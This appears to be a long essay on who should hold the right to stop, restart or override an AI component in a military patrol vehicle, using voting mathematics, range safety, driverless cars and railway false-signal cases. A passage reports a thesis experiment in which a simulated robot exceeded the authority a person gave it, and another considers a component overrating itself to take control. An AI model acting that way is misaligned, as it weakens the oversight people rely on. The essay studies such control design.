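An independent officer can still stop a system that is working properly. In May 2017, Rocket Lab launched its first Electron rocket from New Zealand. About four minutes into the flight, the safety officials' equipment lost contact with the rocket, and they ended the flight as their rules required. The rule was sensible, because a rocket that nobody can track might be heading anywhere. But the rocket was working normally, and a contractor had set up the officials' equipment incorrectly. Rocket Lab's own receivers still had good data, which the officials had no way to see.

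Some rockets now carry a computer that decides whether to destroy them, which removes the need for a radio link and the wait for a command from the ground. The rocket may still not break up immediately. When SpaceX's Starship went out of control in April 2023, it broke up about 40 seconds after the onboard system fired its charges.

Range safety works because an uncrewed rocket can be brought down in an empty area, which protects the public. The patrol vehicle has people aboard, so destroying it is unacceptable, and an ordinary halt could leave them in a minefield. The army could still set limits as range safety does. For example, it could authorise the support centre to stop the vehicle only if it leaves a marked corridor and heads towards a village, and the crew would know that limit before they set off.

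### Stopping driverless cars

A driverless taxi may have no one on board who can take over, so someone outside must be able to help or stop it. Germany's 2021 law assigns this to a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the car during operation and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor must deactivate the driving system without delay when the car signals that this is necessary. If the radio link fails or someone gains unauthorised access to it, the car must put itself in a minimal-risk state, such as standing at the roadside with its hazard lights on.

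The supervisor therefore decides about unusual situations and leaves emergency braking to the car. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, divides the work similarly. Its remote staff answer questions from the car, such as which lane to use around roadworks, but they don't steer, and the car can reject their suggestions.

Too many requests at once can overwhelm the staff of a remote centre. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to thousands of dark traffic lights. The cars normally treat these as four-way stops but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived together that answers came late, and some cars stood still in the road. Waymo suspended the service. A support centre for hundreds of patrol vehicles would face the same rush if one software fault affected them all, and a crew waiting for an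 answer could be under fire.

Firefighters and police officers have a different kind of knowledge because they are at the scene with the car. In January 2023, San Francisco firefighters broke the window of a Cruise driverless taxi to stop it from driving over their hoses. Responders in California have had better options since July 2026, when a state law began requiring companies to staff an emergency phone line at all times and fit each car with a device that lets responders nearby talk to a remote operator. When emergency officials order cars to avoid an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to do so.

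Two minutes is quick for stopping a whole fleet, but a car moving at ten metres a second could travel 1.2 kilometres in that time. A firefighter beside the hose therefore still needs a way to stop the nearest car directly.

Regulators can stop a fleet too, though they take much longer. In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later. The department said Cruise had not initially shown it video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this at the time. Whichever account is correct, a regulator deciding whether to stop a driverless fleet depends on the operator for much of the evidence.

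### Fleet-wide knowledge and its price

The best argument for giving a support centre a control right is that it can see the whole fleet. Suppose a false swerve happens once in every 2,000 hours of driving, and 300 patrol vehicles each drive ten hours a day. One driver would encounter the fault about once in 200 days and might blame the road. The centre would see about ten cases a week and could compare them.

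A mistake by the centre can also affect the whole fleet. A driver who wrongly switches off the steering affects one vehicle, but if the centre does so everywhere, 300 drivers have to take over, some in dust or darkness. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals, and technicians had to repair a large number by hand.

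For most faults, the centre should therefore tell the crews what it knows and let them decide whether to stop the AI. If the centre warns that the steering swerves when the sun is low, a driver can check that warning against the road. But in a cyberattack, a hacked component may seem normal to its crew while the centre can see forty vehicles accept the same strange instruction. The centre then has a strong case for acting itself, preferably by slowing the vehicles down and handing the steering back to the drivers.

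Independence helps only if the outsider has nothing to gain from the wrong decision. A range safety officer earns the same salary whether or not the rocket reaches orbit. The patrol vehicle's maker, however, loses sales if it admits a fault and may face lawsuits if it doesn't. A government that supplies an ally may want to prevent a particular operation. Shutting off the AI might prevent a war crime or leave the ally's soldiers unprotected, and the people in the vehicle would have no say either way.

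Buyers try to limit this dependence by keeping the equipment in their own country. Poland agreed in November 2026 to pay about $300 million over five years for Maven, an American battlefield analysis system made by Palantir. Poland's defence minister said the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces, who would hold "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* points out that this does not settle who updates the software or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave after three years. Holding the servers makes a sudden shut-off harder, but Palantir could still decline to fix a fault or renew the contract.

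A buyer can prepare for a supplier's withdrawal by keeping an older version of the AI that runs without the supplier, and by requiring enough notice to install and test a replacement. When Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic, he required it to keep providing its services for up to six months.

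## When several people hold the right

The driver, the commander and the support centre each know something about the patrol vehicle's AI that the others don't, so an army may want to let all three stop it. The army then needs a rule for when they disagree.

### Rules for combining rights

Under an any-one rule, the component stops as soon as one holder says so. Under an all-agree rule, it keeps running until every holder wants it off. Under a two-of-three rule, it stops when two of the three holders want it off. Under a rank rule, one holder's decision overrides everyone else's. For example, a commander can cancel the driver's stop.

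*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares rules like these for organisations whose members want the same thing but make mistakes when approving or rejecting investment projects. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one member approves it. In a hierarchy, each level sends up only the projects it approves, so a project needs everyone's approval. In a committee, all the members judge every project at the same time, and a project goes ahead if at least a set number approve it.

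In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) showed that a polyarchy, where any one member can approve a project, accepts more projects, good and bad, than a hierarchy, where every member must approve, as long as the members' error rates stay the same. If the project is stopping the AI, approving a bad one is a wrongful stop and rejecting a good one is a missed stop. Letting any one person stop the AI should therefore produce fewer missed stops and more wrongful ones than requiring everyone to agree.

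Suppose each of the three holders would wrongly stop a working component 2% of the time and fail to stop a faulty one 20% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If p is the chance that each votes for a stop, the chance that at least two of them do is:

3p² × (1 − p) + p³

For a working component, p is 0.02 and the result is 0.12%. For a faulty one, p is 0.8 and the result is 89.6%, which leaves 10.4% missed. The same kind of calculation gives the other rows:

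| Rule | Wrongful stops | Missed stops |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 2% | 20% |
| Any one may stop | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 10.4% |
| All must agree | 0.0008% | 48.8% |

Two-of-three is better than a single holder on both counts. Whether it is the best rule depends on how often the component fails and how much each mistake costs. Suppose it is faulty on 1% of occasions, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 99 before anyone votes. A holder is 40 times as likely to vote for a stop when the component is faulty (80%) as when it is working (2%). A vote against a stop is about a fifth as likely when it is faulty (20% compared with 98%). After two votes for a stop and one against, the odds of a fault are:

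(1 ÷ 99) × 40 × 40 × 0.204 ≈ 3.3 to 1

After one vote to stop and two against, the odds that the AI should be stopped are only about 1 to 59. Stopping on a single vote is therefore better only if a missed stop does more than about 59 times as much harm as a wrongful one. Requiring all three votes is better only if a missed stop does less than about 0.3 times as much harm as a wrongful one. Between these limits, requiring two of three votes leads to the least expected harm.

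In the patrol vehicle, a wrongful stop might mean a few minutes of steering by hand, while a missed stop could put the crew in a culvert. A missed stop could easily be more than 59 times as bad as a wrongful one, so the crew should use the any-one rule. For a command that stops all 300 vehicles at once, a wrongful stop does much more harm, and the two-of-three rule looks better.

Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of approvals rises with the size of a committee, but by less than the number of members added, so the votes needed to stop the AI need not grow in proportion to the number of holders. With five of these holders, requiring two votes would minimize expected harm if a missed stop were between about 7 and 1,400 times as harmful as a wrongful one.

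The rank rule is harder to place in the table because its error rates depend on when the commander judges. If the commander judges every case and has the last word, the other votes change nothing, and the team has the commander's error rates of 2% for wrongful stops and 20% for missed stops. If the commander judges only when the driver or the support centre asks for a stop, wrongful stops fall to 0.08% but missed stops rise to 23.2%, because a stop then needs both a request and the commander's agreement. This second arrangement also saves the commander a lot of work, since only about 5% of occasions need a decision. Sah and Stiglitz find that higher evaluation costs favour arrangements like this over committees, in which everybody judges everything.

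### How the rule changes the people

The table assumes that people judge the same way under every rule. In their 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz let members choose how much evidence to require, and members of a polyarchy required more than members of a hierarchy. Someone whose approval is final has more reason to reject doubtful cases than someone whose approval gets a second check.

A team can compensate for a bad rule by changing how readily its members vote for a stop. If the three holders know that all of them must agree, each may vote on weaker evidence. If that raised each holder's rate of wrongful votes to 10% and lowered the rate of missed ones to 5%, the team's rates would be 0.1% for wrongful stops and 14.3% for missed ones, close to the two-of-three result. But a driver who has learned to press the switch on weak evidence would cause too many wrongful stops in a vehicle where one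 press is enough, so a unit that changes the rule has to retrain its drivers.

Equal votes can also give too little weight to the best judge. Suppose the driver has a wrongful-stop rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, while the commander and the support centre each have rates of 5% and 40%. If two of the three must agree to stop the component, the team's wrongful-stop rate falls to 0.35%, but its miss rate is 20.8%, about twice the driver's. If a wrongful stop does little harm, the driver should be able to stop the component alone.

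Sah and Stiglitz leave out holders who don't want the same thing as the rest. If the maker's support centre fears lawsuits and votes for every stop, the any-one rule lets it shut the component down whenever it likes. If it never votes for a stop because stops hurt sales, the all-agree rule lets it block every one. The two-of-three rule limits the damage. If the centre always votes yes, either of the other two holders can stop the component, which gives 4% wrongful stops and 4% missed stops. If the centre always votes no, the other two must agree, which gives 0.04% wrongful stops and 36% missed stops.

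### Shared displays

Three people looking at the same faulty screen may all make the same mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is a familiar problem in the automatic systems that shut down refineries and power stations when sensors detect danger. These systems often use a vote among sensors to trigger a shutdown. *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* calculates that common causes account for most of the false shutdowns that originate in sensors and logic units.

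Voting may not protect against even one unit's failure. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that shut down when one of its three controllers failed, despite two-of-three voting. The logs showed simultaneous fire, gas and emergency-button signals, but nothing else in the plant was wrong.

Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* distinguishes a shock that makes several parts fail at the same moment from a stress, such as heat or vibration, that makes them fail over a period of time. People can fail together in both ways. Glare from a low sun could blind the driver and the commander at once, and after fourteen hours on the road both will be slower to notice anything.

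Suppose half of each holder's mistakes come from a display that all three share, and the rest are independent. Each holder still wrongly stops the AI 2% of the time and misses 20% of the necessary stops.

| Rule | Wrongful stops | Missed stops |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 2% | 20% |
| Any one may stop | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Two of three | 1.0% | 13.1% |
| All must agree | 1.0% | 36.8% |

When the holders share a display, the any-one rule misses about 13 times as many faults as it does without one, and the two-of-three rule makes nearly nine times as many wrongful stops. If a missed stop is 20 times as harmful as a wrongful one, mistakes under the two-of-three rule do 63% less harm than a single holder's without the shared display, but only 39% less with it.

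The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has dealt with common-cause failures partly by requiring diversity and defence in depth, meaning different kinds of equipment and several layers of protection. The patrol vehicle's crew could do something similar. The driver could judge by the road and the feel of the wheel, the commander by a separate camera, and the support centre by fleet records. This would add much more than giving each of them a copy of the component's own hazard display.

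If the commander says "it's fine" before the driver has decided, the driver's vote is also no longer independent. Silent voting would prevent this, but it would also stop the driver from explaining that the "obstacle" is a shadow, which could quickly settle the matter. Sah and Stiglitz consider only yes-or-no votes because they assume that sharing everything is impractical. A crew with time to talk should exchange reasons first and vote only if they still disagree.

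### Voting delay

A vote takes as long as the slowest person whose vote is required. With the delays assumed earlier, the driver alone can stop the component in 1.5 seconds, but a stop takes 5 seconds if the commander must agree and 20 if the support centre must too.

A vote that arrives too late counts as a missed stop. If the culvert is four seconds away, only the driver can vote in time, so the any-one rule misses 20% of faults and the other rules miss all of them. If the crew has ten seconds, the driver and the commander can both vote. The any-one rule then misses 4%, and two-of-three misses 36% because it needs both votes. Two-of-three has the advantage shown in the first table only when all three people have time to vote.

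Sah and Stiglitz assume that committees decide faster than hierarchies because the members judge at the same time instead of one after another. This fits a crew in which everyone has their own button, but not one in which the commander first has to hear about the problem from the driver.

The rule also has to specify what happens when someone doesn't respond. If the link to the support centre is down, a two-of-three rule requires both the driver and commander to agree, even though nobody chose that requirement. One design for a nuclear reactor's protection system avoids this by changing the rule as channels fail. With four working channels, two must agree before the reactor shuts down. With one channel known to be faulty, two of the remaining three must agree, and with two faulty, either of the remaining two is enough. If three or four are faulty, the reactor shuts down automatically. The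 patrol vehicle could likewise let either the driver or the commander switch off the AI when it loses the link, but only if the crew would rather have a wrongful stop than a missed one.

### Who may turn it back on

A rule for stopping the component is of little use without a matching rule for restarting it. Suppose the driver, the commander and the support centre may each stop or restart the component, and the driver stops it because of a fault. If the other two each independently have a 20% chance of believing that it works, there is a 36% chance that at least one of them would switch it back on.

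If the component should run only while nobody objects, any holder must be able to stop it and all must agree to restart it. Sah and Stiglitz likewise note that letting any member veto a project is equivalent to requiring everyone's approval. But they add that a veto needs more communication, because whoever rejects a project has to tell the others, as a driver does after switching off the steering.

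Requiring everyone's agreement also means that a vehicle out of radio range might never get its steering back. It is more practical to give one person the right to restart the component, as the offshore stop-work rule does, and that person need not be the one who stopped it. Whoever is closest is well placed to stop a component because the need is often urgent, while a restart can usually wait for someone who can find out what went wrong. The support centre may be able to tell a software fault from a dirty camera, and the commander knows whether the next stretch of road is a good place to try again.

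Restarting is also dangerous. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists hazards during restoration among the consequences of a wrongful shutdown, along with lost production and stress on equipment. The Ethiopian Airlines crew restored their electric trim because they needed it, which also reactivated MCAS. In the patrol vehicle, the driver should have to confirm that they are ready before the component takes over driving, even if the commander orders the restart.

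There are exceptions. A driver who presses the switch by accident should be able to undo it within a few seconds. If a convoy needs the component to keep its vehicles apart in thick dust, waiting for the support centre's diagnosis could cause a collision.

To keep the commander from undoing every stop, the unit could allow a restart only after something has changed, such as the camera being cleaned or the light improving, and require the commander to state the reason over the intercom. The commander could still invent a reason, but it would be recorded.

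### Asking first or allowing a veto

Mathematically, it makes no difference whether a person must approve an action or may veto it, provided they judge every case equally carefully. An experiment with simulated drones suggests that people don't judge every case equally carefully.

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues had people supervise four drones that photographed soldiers and other targets. Each person flew one five-minute mission under each of four conditions. In the manual condition, the person labelled every target as friendly, enemy or neutral. In the advice condition, the drone suggested a label. In the consent condition, the drone filled in the label and the person confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drone's label stood unless the person opened the record and changed it. The drones labelled about 92% of targets correctly.

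People identified significantly more targets correctly under consent and veto than under the other two, with less stress and a lower workload. Consent and veto didn't differ significantly. But the drones mislabelled two targets in each mission where they did the labelling, and people left the largest share of these errors uncorrected under veto. If a person did nothing under veto, 22 of the 24 targets the drones found would still be labelled correctly, so a good score doesn't show that anyone was checking.

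The results cover 41 of the 49 people who finished. Rebensky and colleagues excluded six because their trust ratings, or the number of photographs they took themselves, were far from the average. These six may supervise a machine most differently from everyone else.

The patrol vehicle could ask for consent before slower decisions, such as changing the route, but not before every swerve, because the driver would have too little time to answer. People also rated consent the most effective arrangement, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for veto.

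### Authority that shifts

So far, each person's right has stayed the same throughout the patrol, but a team can also shift authority as conditions change. The driver might have the final word on an open road, the AI component in the last second before a collision, and the commander in a minefield. This gives the decision to whoever judges best at the time, but somebody or something has to decide when authority should shift.

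Mandischer, Usai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas*, propose to settle this by measurement. They adapt a method that German occupational specialists use to match people with disabilities to jobs. It rates what a task requires and what the person can do on the same scale. The capability delta is the gap between them for the whole team:

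delta = requirement − team's capability

If the delta is positive, the team can't do the task as it stands. One member leads, the other supports by filling the gap, and the two negotiate control while observing each other's abilities. Some abilities add up, as when two members lift a crate together, but with others the team can do no better than its best member. For example, suppose reading the road in dust requires a 4, the driver manages a 2 and the component a 3. The delta is 1 whoever leads, so the vehicle should stop or slow down until the task gets easier.

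Mandischer and colleagues, like Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, count time among the resources that an ability requires, which supports handing over control in emergencies. But the capability delta is still a theory, and it depends on accurate ratings. If the component rates both itself and the driver, it effectively decides who is in charge, and a component with a mud-covered camera may overrate itself.

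*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) tested shifting authority in an office game in which fifty participants sorted deliveries with a simulated robot. Each participant played three eight-minute rounds with one of five versions of the robot, with ten people per version. Four versions had a fixed level of autonomy, ranging from only taking orders to acting and reporting afterwards. The fifth changed its own level according to preset rules. For instance, if it was confident about which label the person needed, it brought the label, and otherwise it asked.

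| Robot's autonomy | Average score | Commands from the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 206 | 30 |
| Low | 197 | 31 |
| Moderate | 203 | 19 |
| High | 211 | 16 |
| Shifting | 220 | 17.5 |

Teams with the shifting robot had the highest average score, described in the paper's abstract as the best performance, but none of the differences in score was statistically significant. Scores within the group had a standard deviation of 36, so its nine-point lead over the high-autonomy robot could easily be chance. With only ten people per version, the experiment could also have missed a real benefit.

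The study did find that teams accepted significantly more deliveries with the high-autonomy and shifting robots than with the rest. The participants often couldn't see the doorbell, and these robots could answer it without asking. This is good evidence for letting a machine act alone when it has information that the person lacks and a mistake would do little harm. It is weaker evidence for a rule that changes the level of autonomy, since constant high autonomy did about as well. The person also kept the power to overrule the robot at any time, so only the initiative shifted.

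In *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, 30 people led a simulated rescue with two robots. One searched independently, and the other, a helper, took orders from the person. After about four minutes, the searching robot exceeded the authority the person had given it by sending the helper on a job without asking. It then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also became less autonomous and offered a button that barred it from requesting the helper.

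Kroon expected the button to restore trust, but found no significant difference between the groups. Average trust fell from 60.2 to 58.8 after the promise alone and from 61.7 to 55.1 after the promise with the button. The simulation became much slower towards the end, which may have annoyed all the participants. They were recruited from Kroon's own social network.

Nine of the 15 people who had the button used it to bar the robot at least once, and eight of those nine later lifted the ban. Four finished the mission with the ban in force. People evidently wanted to use this kind of right temporarily and then hand the authority back. One participant in the other group wrote that it felt "as if control could be taken from me at any time".

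A person can decide when authority shifts in the patrol vehicle, which is slow but easy to understand, or the component can decide, which is quick but lets a faulty machine give itself more authority. A rule written before the patrol can instead tie authority to something the crew can see and the component can measure, such as the vehicle's speed or position. A preset rule seems best for most shifts, because the army can test it and the crew knows what to expect. The component should still be able to give up authority when its confidence is low, but only to someone who has confirmed that they are ready to take it.

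A shift must also leave exactly one party in control. If the component hands back the steering while the driver thinks the component is still on, nobody is steering. If the sun keeps going behind clouds, a rule based on brightness could pass the steering back and forth every few seconds. The designers could prevent this by requiring at least a minute between shifts unless someone stops the component.

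### Locking out the operator

The most extreme shift takes authority away from the operator and doesn't let them take it back. In 2006, Boeing received a patent for an "uninterruptible" autopilot to defeat hijackers. Pilots, sensors on the aircraft or a government agency using a radio or satellite link could switch it on. Nobody on board could then switch it off, and the aircraft would fly to a chosen airport and land. Safety concerns, including the risk of hacking, have kept the system out of use. Nobody has produced evidence for conspiracy theories that some airliners secretly carry one.

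On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend. The aircraft crashed in the French Alps about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines had strengthened their cockpit doors after the hijackings of September 2001, so the door was also a lockout, designed to stop a dangerous person outside the cockpit.

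An uninterruptible autopilot might have saved that flight if someone on the ground had switched it on in time. They would have had to work out within ten minutes why an aircraft was descending and its crew wasn't answering. The cause might have been a loss of cabin pressure, which calls for a rapid descent and leaves the crew little time for the radio. In that case, locking the crew out could have left nobody able to handle the emergency.

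Wrongful lockouts could easily outnumber justified ones. If airlines made 40 million flights a year and the system wrongly took over on one in ten million, it would lock out four innocent crews a year. Pilots deliberately crash airliners much less often than that. Most of the four flights might land safely, but if a sensor gave a false reading, as one did on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the crew could not correct for it. The fighter aircraft's ground-collision system avoids this problem because it takes over for only a few seconds and the pilot can disable it.

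A lockout makes more sense in the patrol vehicle, where the component can stop the vehicle safely if needed. If the driver is drunk or a hijacker has taken the wheel, the commander could lock the driver's controls, and the vehicle would slow down and stop. The lockout should apply to one person at a time, so that somebody on board can always lift it. If the support centre could lock out the whole crew, a hacker who broke into the centre could leave them stuck in an ambush. Since responsibility shouldn't exceed authority, a driver who is locked out shouldn't answer for what the vehicle does next.

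### The three arrangements compared

A team can combine rights by letting the driver stop the component, the commander restart it and the support centre send warnings. But Sah and Stiglitz observe that each person matters less to a decision as more people have to approve it. If the commander, the driver and the support centre all had to agree, each could blame the other two. The table compares each arrangement on its own in the patrol vehicle.

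| | Commander-only control | Self-service control | Third-party override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds in the same cabin, minutes up a chain of command | Fastest, if the driver is watching the road | Usually too slow for a swerve, but can act before departure |
| Information | The mission and the other vehicles | The road and the feel of the wheel | Faults across the fleet, but little about this road |
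| Motive | Completing the mission, perhaps at some risk to the crew | Staying safe, but also getting rid of a nuisance | Sales, lawsuits or politics, unless the outsider is independent |
| Reachability | Poor if the commander is wounded, busy or out of radio contact | Good unless the driver is hurt or locked out | None without a data link, except for limits set beforehand |
| Accountability | One named person decides | Clear who pressed the switch, but the driver may take the blame for a poor fallback | Often hard to enforce across a contract or a border |

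## Safeguards against misuse of the right to override

Every extra person who may switch off the patrol vehicle's AI is another person who could do so for a bad reason. Voting rules reduce honest mistakes, but they offer less protection against people who mean harm, act under threat or have stopped paying attention.

### Five kinds of misuse

Sabotage means using the right to override in order to do harm. A driver paid by the enemy could disable the hazard detection just before reaching a minefield, and an intruder could send the same command over the data link.

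Someone can also use the right to override for private advantage, at the team's expense. A driver in a hurry might switch off the automatic steering because it keeps to the speed limit. A supplier could threaten to shut off the AI during a dispute over money.

Someone else may coerce the holder of the right to override into using it or not using it. A hijacker with a gun is the obvious example, but a commander also coerces a driver by threatening to drop them from the crew for switching off a faulty component.

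Carelessness includes knocking the switch with a knee, or typing the wrong vehicle number at the support centre.

Routine bypassing often begins with a sensible decision. For example, after the automatic steering has swerved at shadows for a week, drivers start switching it off at the gate every morning, even on cloudy days when it works well.

A person can be wrong to switch off the AI without misusing the right to do so. A driver might, for example, honestly mistake a real obstacle for a shadow. Switching off the AI looks the same whatever the motive, so investigators may need months to work out whether it was misuse and, if so, what kind.

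### The Polish trains

Polish trains carry a radio device that applies the emergency brake when it receives a particular signal. Over a weekend in August 2023, unauthorised people sent this signal in several parts of the country. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that false signals on the Friday night delayed more than 20 trains in the north-west. In some incidents, the Russian national anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin played over the radios. On the Sunday, police detained two men, one of them a police officer, in a flat in the north-eastern city of Białystok.

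The signal needed no authentication, so the equipment on the trains couldn't distinguish one sent by a railway dispatcher from one sent by a stranger. Nobody could tell the motive from the signal either. A Polish cybersecurity website called the incidents pranks, while a deputy interior minister saw them as an attempt to destabilise the country before an election.

The two men's signals had stopped, or threatened to stop, 18 trains. A court sentenced one man to two years in prison and the other to 18 months. An appeal court reduced the sentences to one year for one man and a fine of 16,000 zloty for the other, who had helped investigators, according to TVN24's *Po sygnałach radio-stop pociągi nagle stawały. Sąd łagodzi kary*. Both courts found no direct danger to people or property, and the appeal judge said that the trains had stopped and the system had worked.

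The harm was small because a train can usually stop safely on its own track. Another series of false signals stopped 25 trains for an average of seven minutes each, less than three hours in total, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. The head of the company that runs the tracks said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie polskim liniom kolejowym jeszcze rok* that the dispatcher and driver now check at once whether a signal was genuine, and that the train leaves within minutes if it wasn't. The railway lets anyone's signal stop a train, then checks the signal before the train restarts. The patrol vehicle couldn't rely on this under fire, because a few minutes' halt might get the crew killed.

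Adding authentication to a system already in use is slow. Poland's Ministry of Infrastructure says that in 2024 the track company began replacing 500 old radio sets with ones designed for a signal that is harder to imitate. The company can switch off the old analogue system completely only when digital radio is running. TVN24's *W przyszłym roku pociągi przyspieszą do 250 km/h* (2025) reports that the digital network covers less than 10% of the country's railway lines and is now forecast to be finished in 2030, 13 years after the contract was awarded.

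In the meantime, the authorities have to catch offenders one at a time. In south-western Poland, false signals began in March 2024, and it took five agencies and the regional police to find the man accused of sending them, according to *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* by ABW, Poland's internal security agency. An army that wants authenticated commands should require them in the contract before the maker builds the first vehicle.

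### Checking the command

An authenticated command carries proof of who sent it, usually a digital signature made with a secret key. It should also carry a time or a serial number, so that an enemy can't record a genuine command and send it again later. These checks stop outsiders, but not a technician who deliberately misuses a valid key. They can also block a genuine command if the clocks disagree or someone has replaced the vehicle's computer without loading the new key.

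The driver's own switch doesn't need authentication, because anyone who presses it is already inside the vehicle. Factories also leave emergency stops unauthenticated. They make the button easy to find so that a bystander or a panicked worker can use it, and they usually wire it so that a broken wire stops the machine. This accepts some wrongful stops to avoid missing a necessary one, which is reasonable for a lathe but less so for a vehicle on a bend.

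A guard against accidental use can be as simple as a hinged cover over the switch or a button that the driver has to hold down. At the support centre, the screen could ask the technician to retype the vehicle's number. These guards work well against carelessness but hardly hinder anyone who means to press the switch. They also cause delay. If lifting the cover takes half a second, a vehicle moving at 15 metres a second travels another 7.5 metres, and a cover clogged with frozen mud could take far longer to lift. Recessing the switch so that a knee can't reach it may prevent the same accidents without any delay.

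Under two-person confirmation, a command takes effect only when a second authorised person agrees. This can stop a lone saboteur, a selfish decision or a typing error. It also makes coercion harder, because a hijacker has to threaten two people who may be in different places. But the second person has to be available, awake and willing to say no. If a junior technician confirms whatever the shift supervisor types, the procedure delays commands and adds very little safety.

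Adding a second person can also create new risks. After the Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out in 2015, many airlines required two people in the cockpit, so a flight attendant had to come in whenever a pilot left. German airlines had dropped the rule by 2017. Critics had pointed out that it kept the cockpit door open for longer and gave more people access to the controls.

### Limiting what a command can do

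Narrowing the right to override limits the damage any one command can cause. The support centre might be allowed to disable the steering but not the hazard warnings, or to disable the steering only in vehicles with a particular software version. The army could also limit each technician to disabling ten vehicles every ten minutes. A saboteur would then need nearly five hours to reach all 300, and somebody would probably notice before then. The cap would also slow down a genuine rescue, because disabling forty hacked vehicles would take half an hour. The centre therefore needs a way to lift the cap, preferably with a second person's agreement.

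Limiting the scope of the right to override also protects its holder from coercion. Some shops post signs saying that staff can't open the safe, which gives robbers less reason to threaten them. Similarly, an attacker has less to gain from threatening a technician who can't disable a whole fleet alone.

Automatic expiry ends a permission or an override after a set time. A technician could receive one hour's permission to shut down one vehicle, after which a stolen password could not be used to shut it down. Expiry also discourages routine bypassing. If drivers have to switch off the automated steering again at the start of each patrol, someone has to decide to do so each time, and the unit gets a record of how often that happens.

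When an override expires, the component can come back on while the crew still need it off, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX. In the patrol vehicle, the display should therefore show a question when the override expires, and the automated steering should stay off until the driver answers. Better still, the override could expire only when the vehicle is parked.

### Why people defeat safety devices

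Factory workers have long bypassed safety devices as a matter of routine. Many dangerous machines, for example, have an interlock, which stops the machine when someone opens its guard. In a survey published in 2006, the federation of German industrial accident insurers estimated that workers permanently or temporarily bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines. The figure comes from questionnaires, so it may be quite inaccurate, but even half that share would be far too high to blame on a few reckless people.

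Workers usually defeat interlocks for practical reasons. A worker setting up a machine or clearing a jam may need to see the tool moving, but the closed guard blocks the view and opening it stops the machine. The worker therefore defeats the interlock and may never restore it. Workers also do this to save time, particularly when a supervisor wants the output and doesn't ask how they achieved it.

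Designers can provide a special mode in which the machine runs slowly with the guard open, and only while the worker holds down a switch. The worker can then clear a jam without defeating any safeguard, whereas stricter locks alone would leave the machine jammed. Similarly, the patrol vehicle could have a low-sun mode that keeps the automatic steering on but makes the vehicle brake gently for doubtful obstacles instead of swerving. This would remove the drivers' main reason for switching the steering off at the gate.

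Some warships have a more drastic version, known as battleshort. It overrides the equipment's protections so the ship can keep fighting, even if this damages the equipment or injures someone. An official bypass like this is dangerous, but at least the designers know it exists and the captain knows when it is on.

### Logs, reasons and later review

Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records. Staff can normally open only the records they need for their own patients, but in an emergency they can often override this limit by stating a reason, known as "breaking the glass". Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital records system in 2006 and found that staff used such exceptions too often and too widely for them to be exceptional.

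Searching the hospital's logs for misuse was unrealistic because they were huge and many of the recorded reasons were preset phrases or uninformative. But the informative reasons showed that some legitimate tasks weren't covered by the normal permissions. The hospital could have extended the permissions to those tasks, leaving fewer exceptions to investigate.

A log also has to keep the right details for long enough. A Finnish nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues had read her medical record. Her hospital's system kept only the five most recent viewings and identified the department instead of the person, so she couldn't prove who had looked. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2008 that Finland had failed to protect her privacy.

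For the patrol vehicle, the log should record who stopped or restarted the component, when, and what its sensors detected at the time. The person whose actions it records must not be able to edit it. One method is to send a copy to a separate organisation immediately, and another is to link each entry mathematically to the one before, so that a deletion leaves a visible break. If the vehicle loses its connection, it can store the entries and send them later. A log discourages people from using the override for private advantage and helps investigators find a saboteur, but it won't deter an attacker who doesn't expect to be caught or doesn't care. It also exposes the crew's behaviour to their superiors, and an enemy who captures it could learn the crew's route.

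Asking the driver for a reason makes a selfish stop slightly harder, because the driver has to invent an excuse that fits the sensor data. The question must come after the stop. A few spoken words over the intercom, such as "steering pulled left, nothing there", would take seconds and give the engineers more information than a choice from a menu of preset reasons. A long form would discourage necessary stops as well as selfish ones.

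Someone then has to read the entries. If each of 300 vehicles has two stops a day and a review takes ten minutes, reviewing every stop takes 100 hours of work a day. Reviewing a random one in 20 takes five hours. If a driver misuses the switch ten times a month, reviewers have a 40% chance of checking at least one of those stops within a month and a 95% chance within six months. But they have only a 5% chance of checking a single act of sabotage. The unit should therefore also review every stop that comes before an accident or affects several vehicles.

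### Two keys and coded locks

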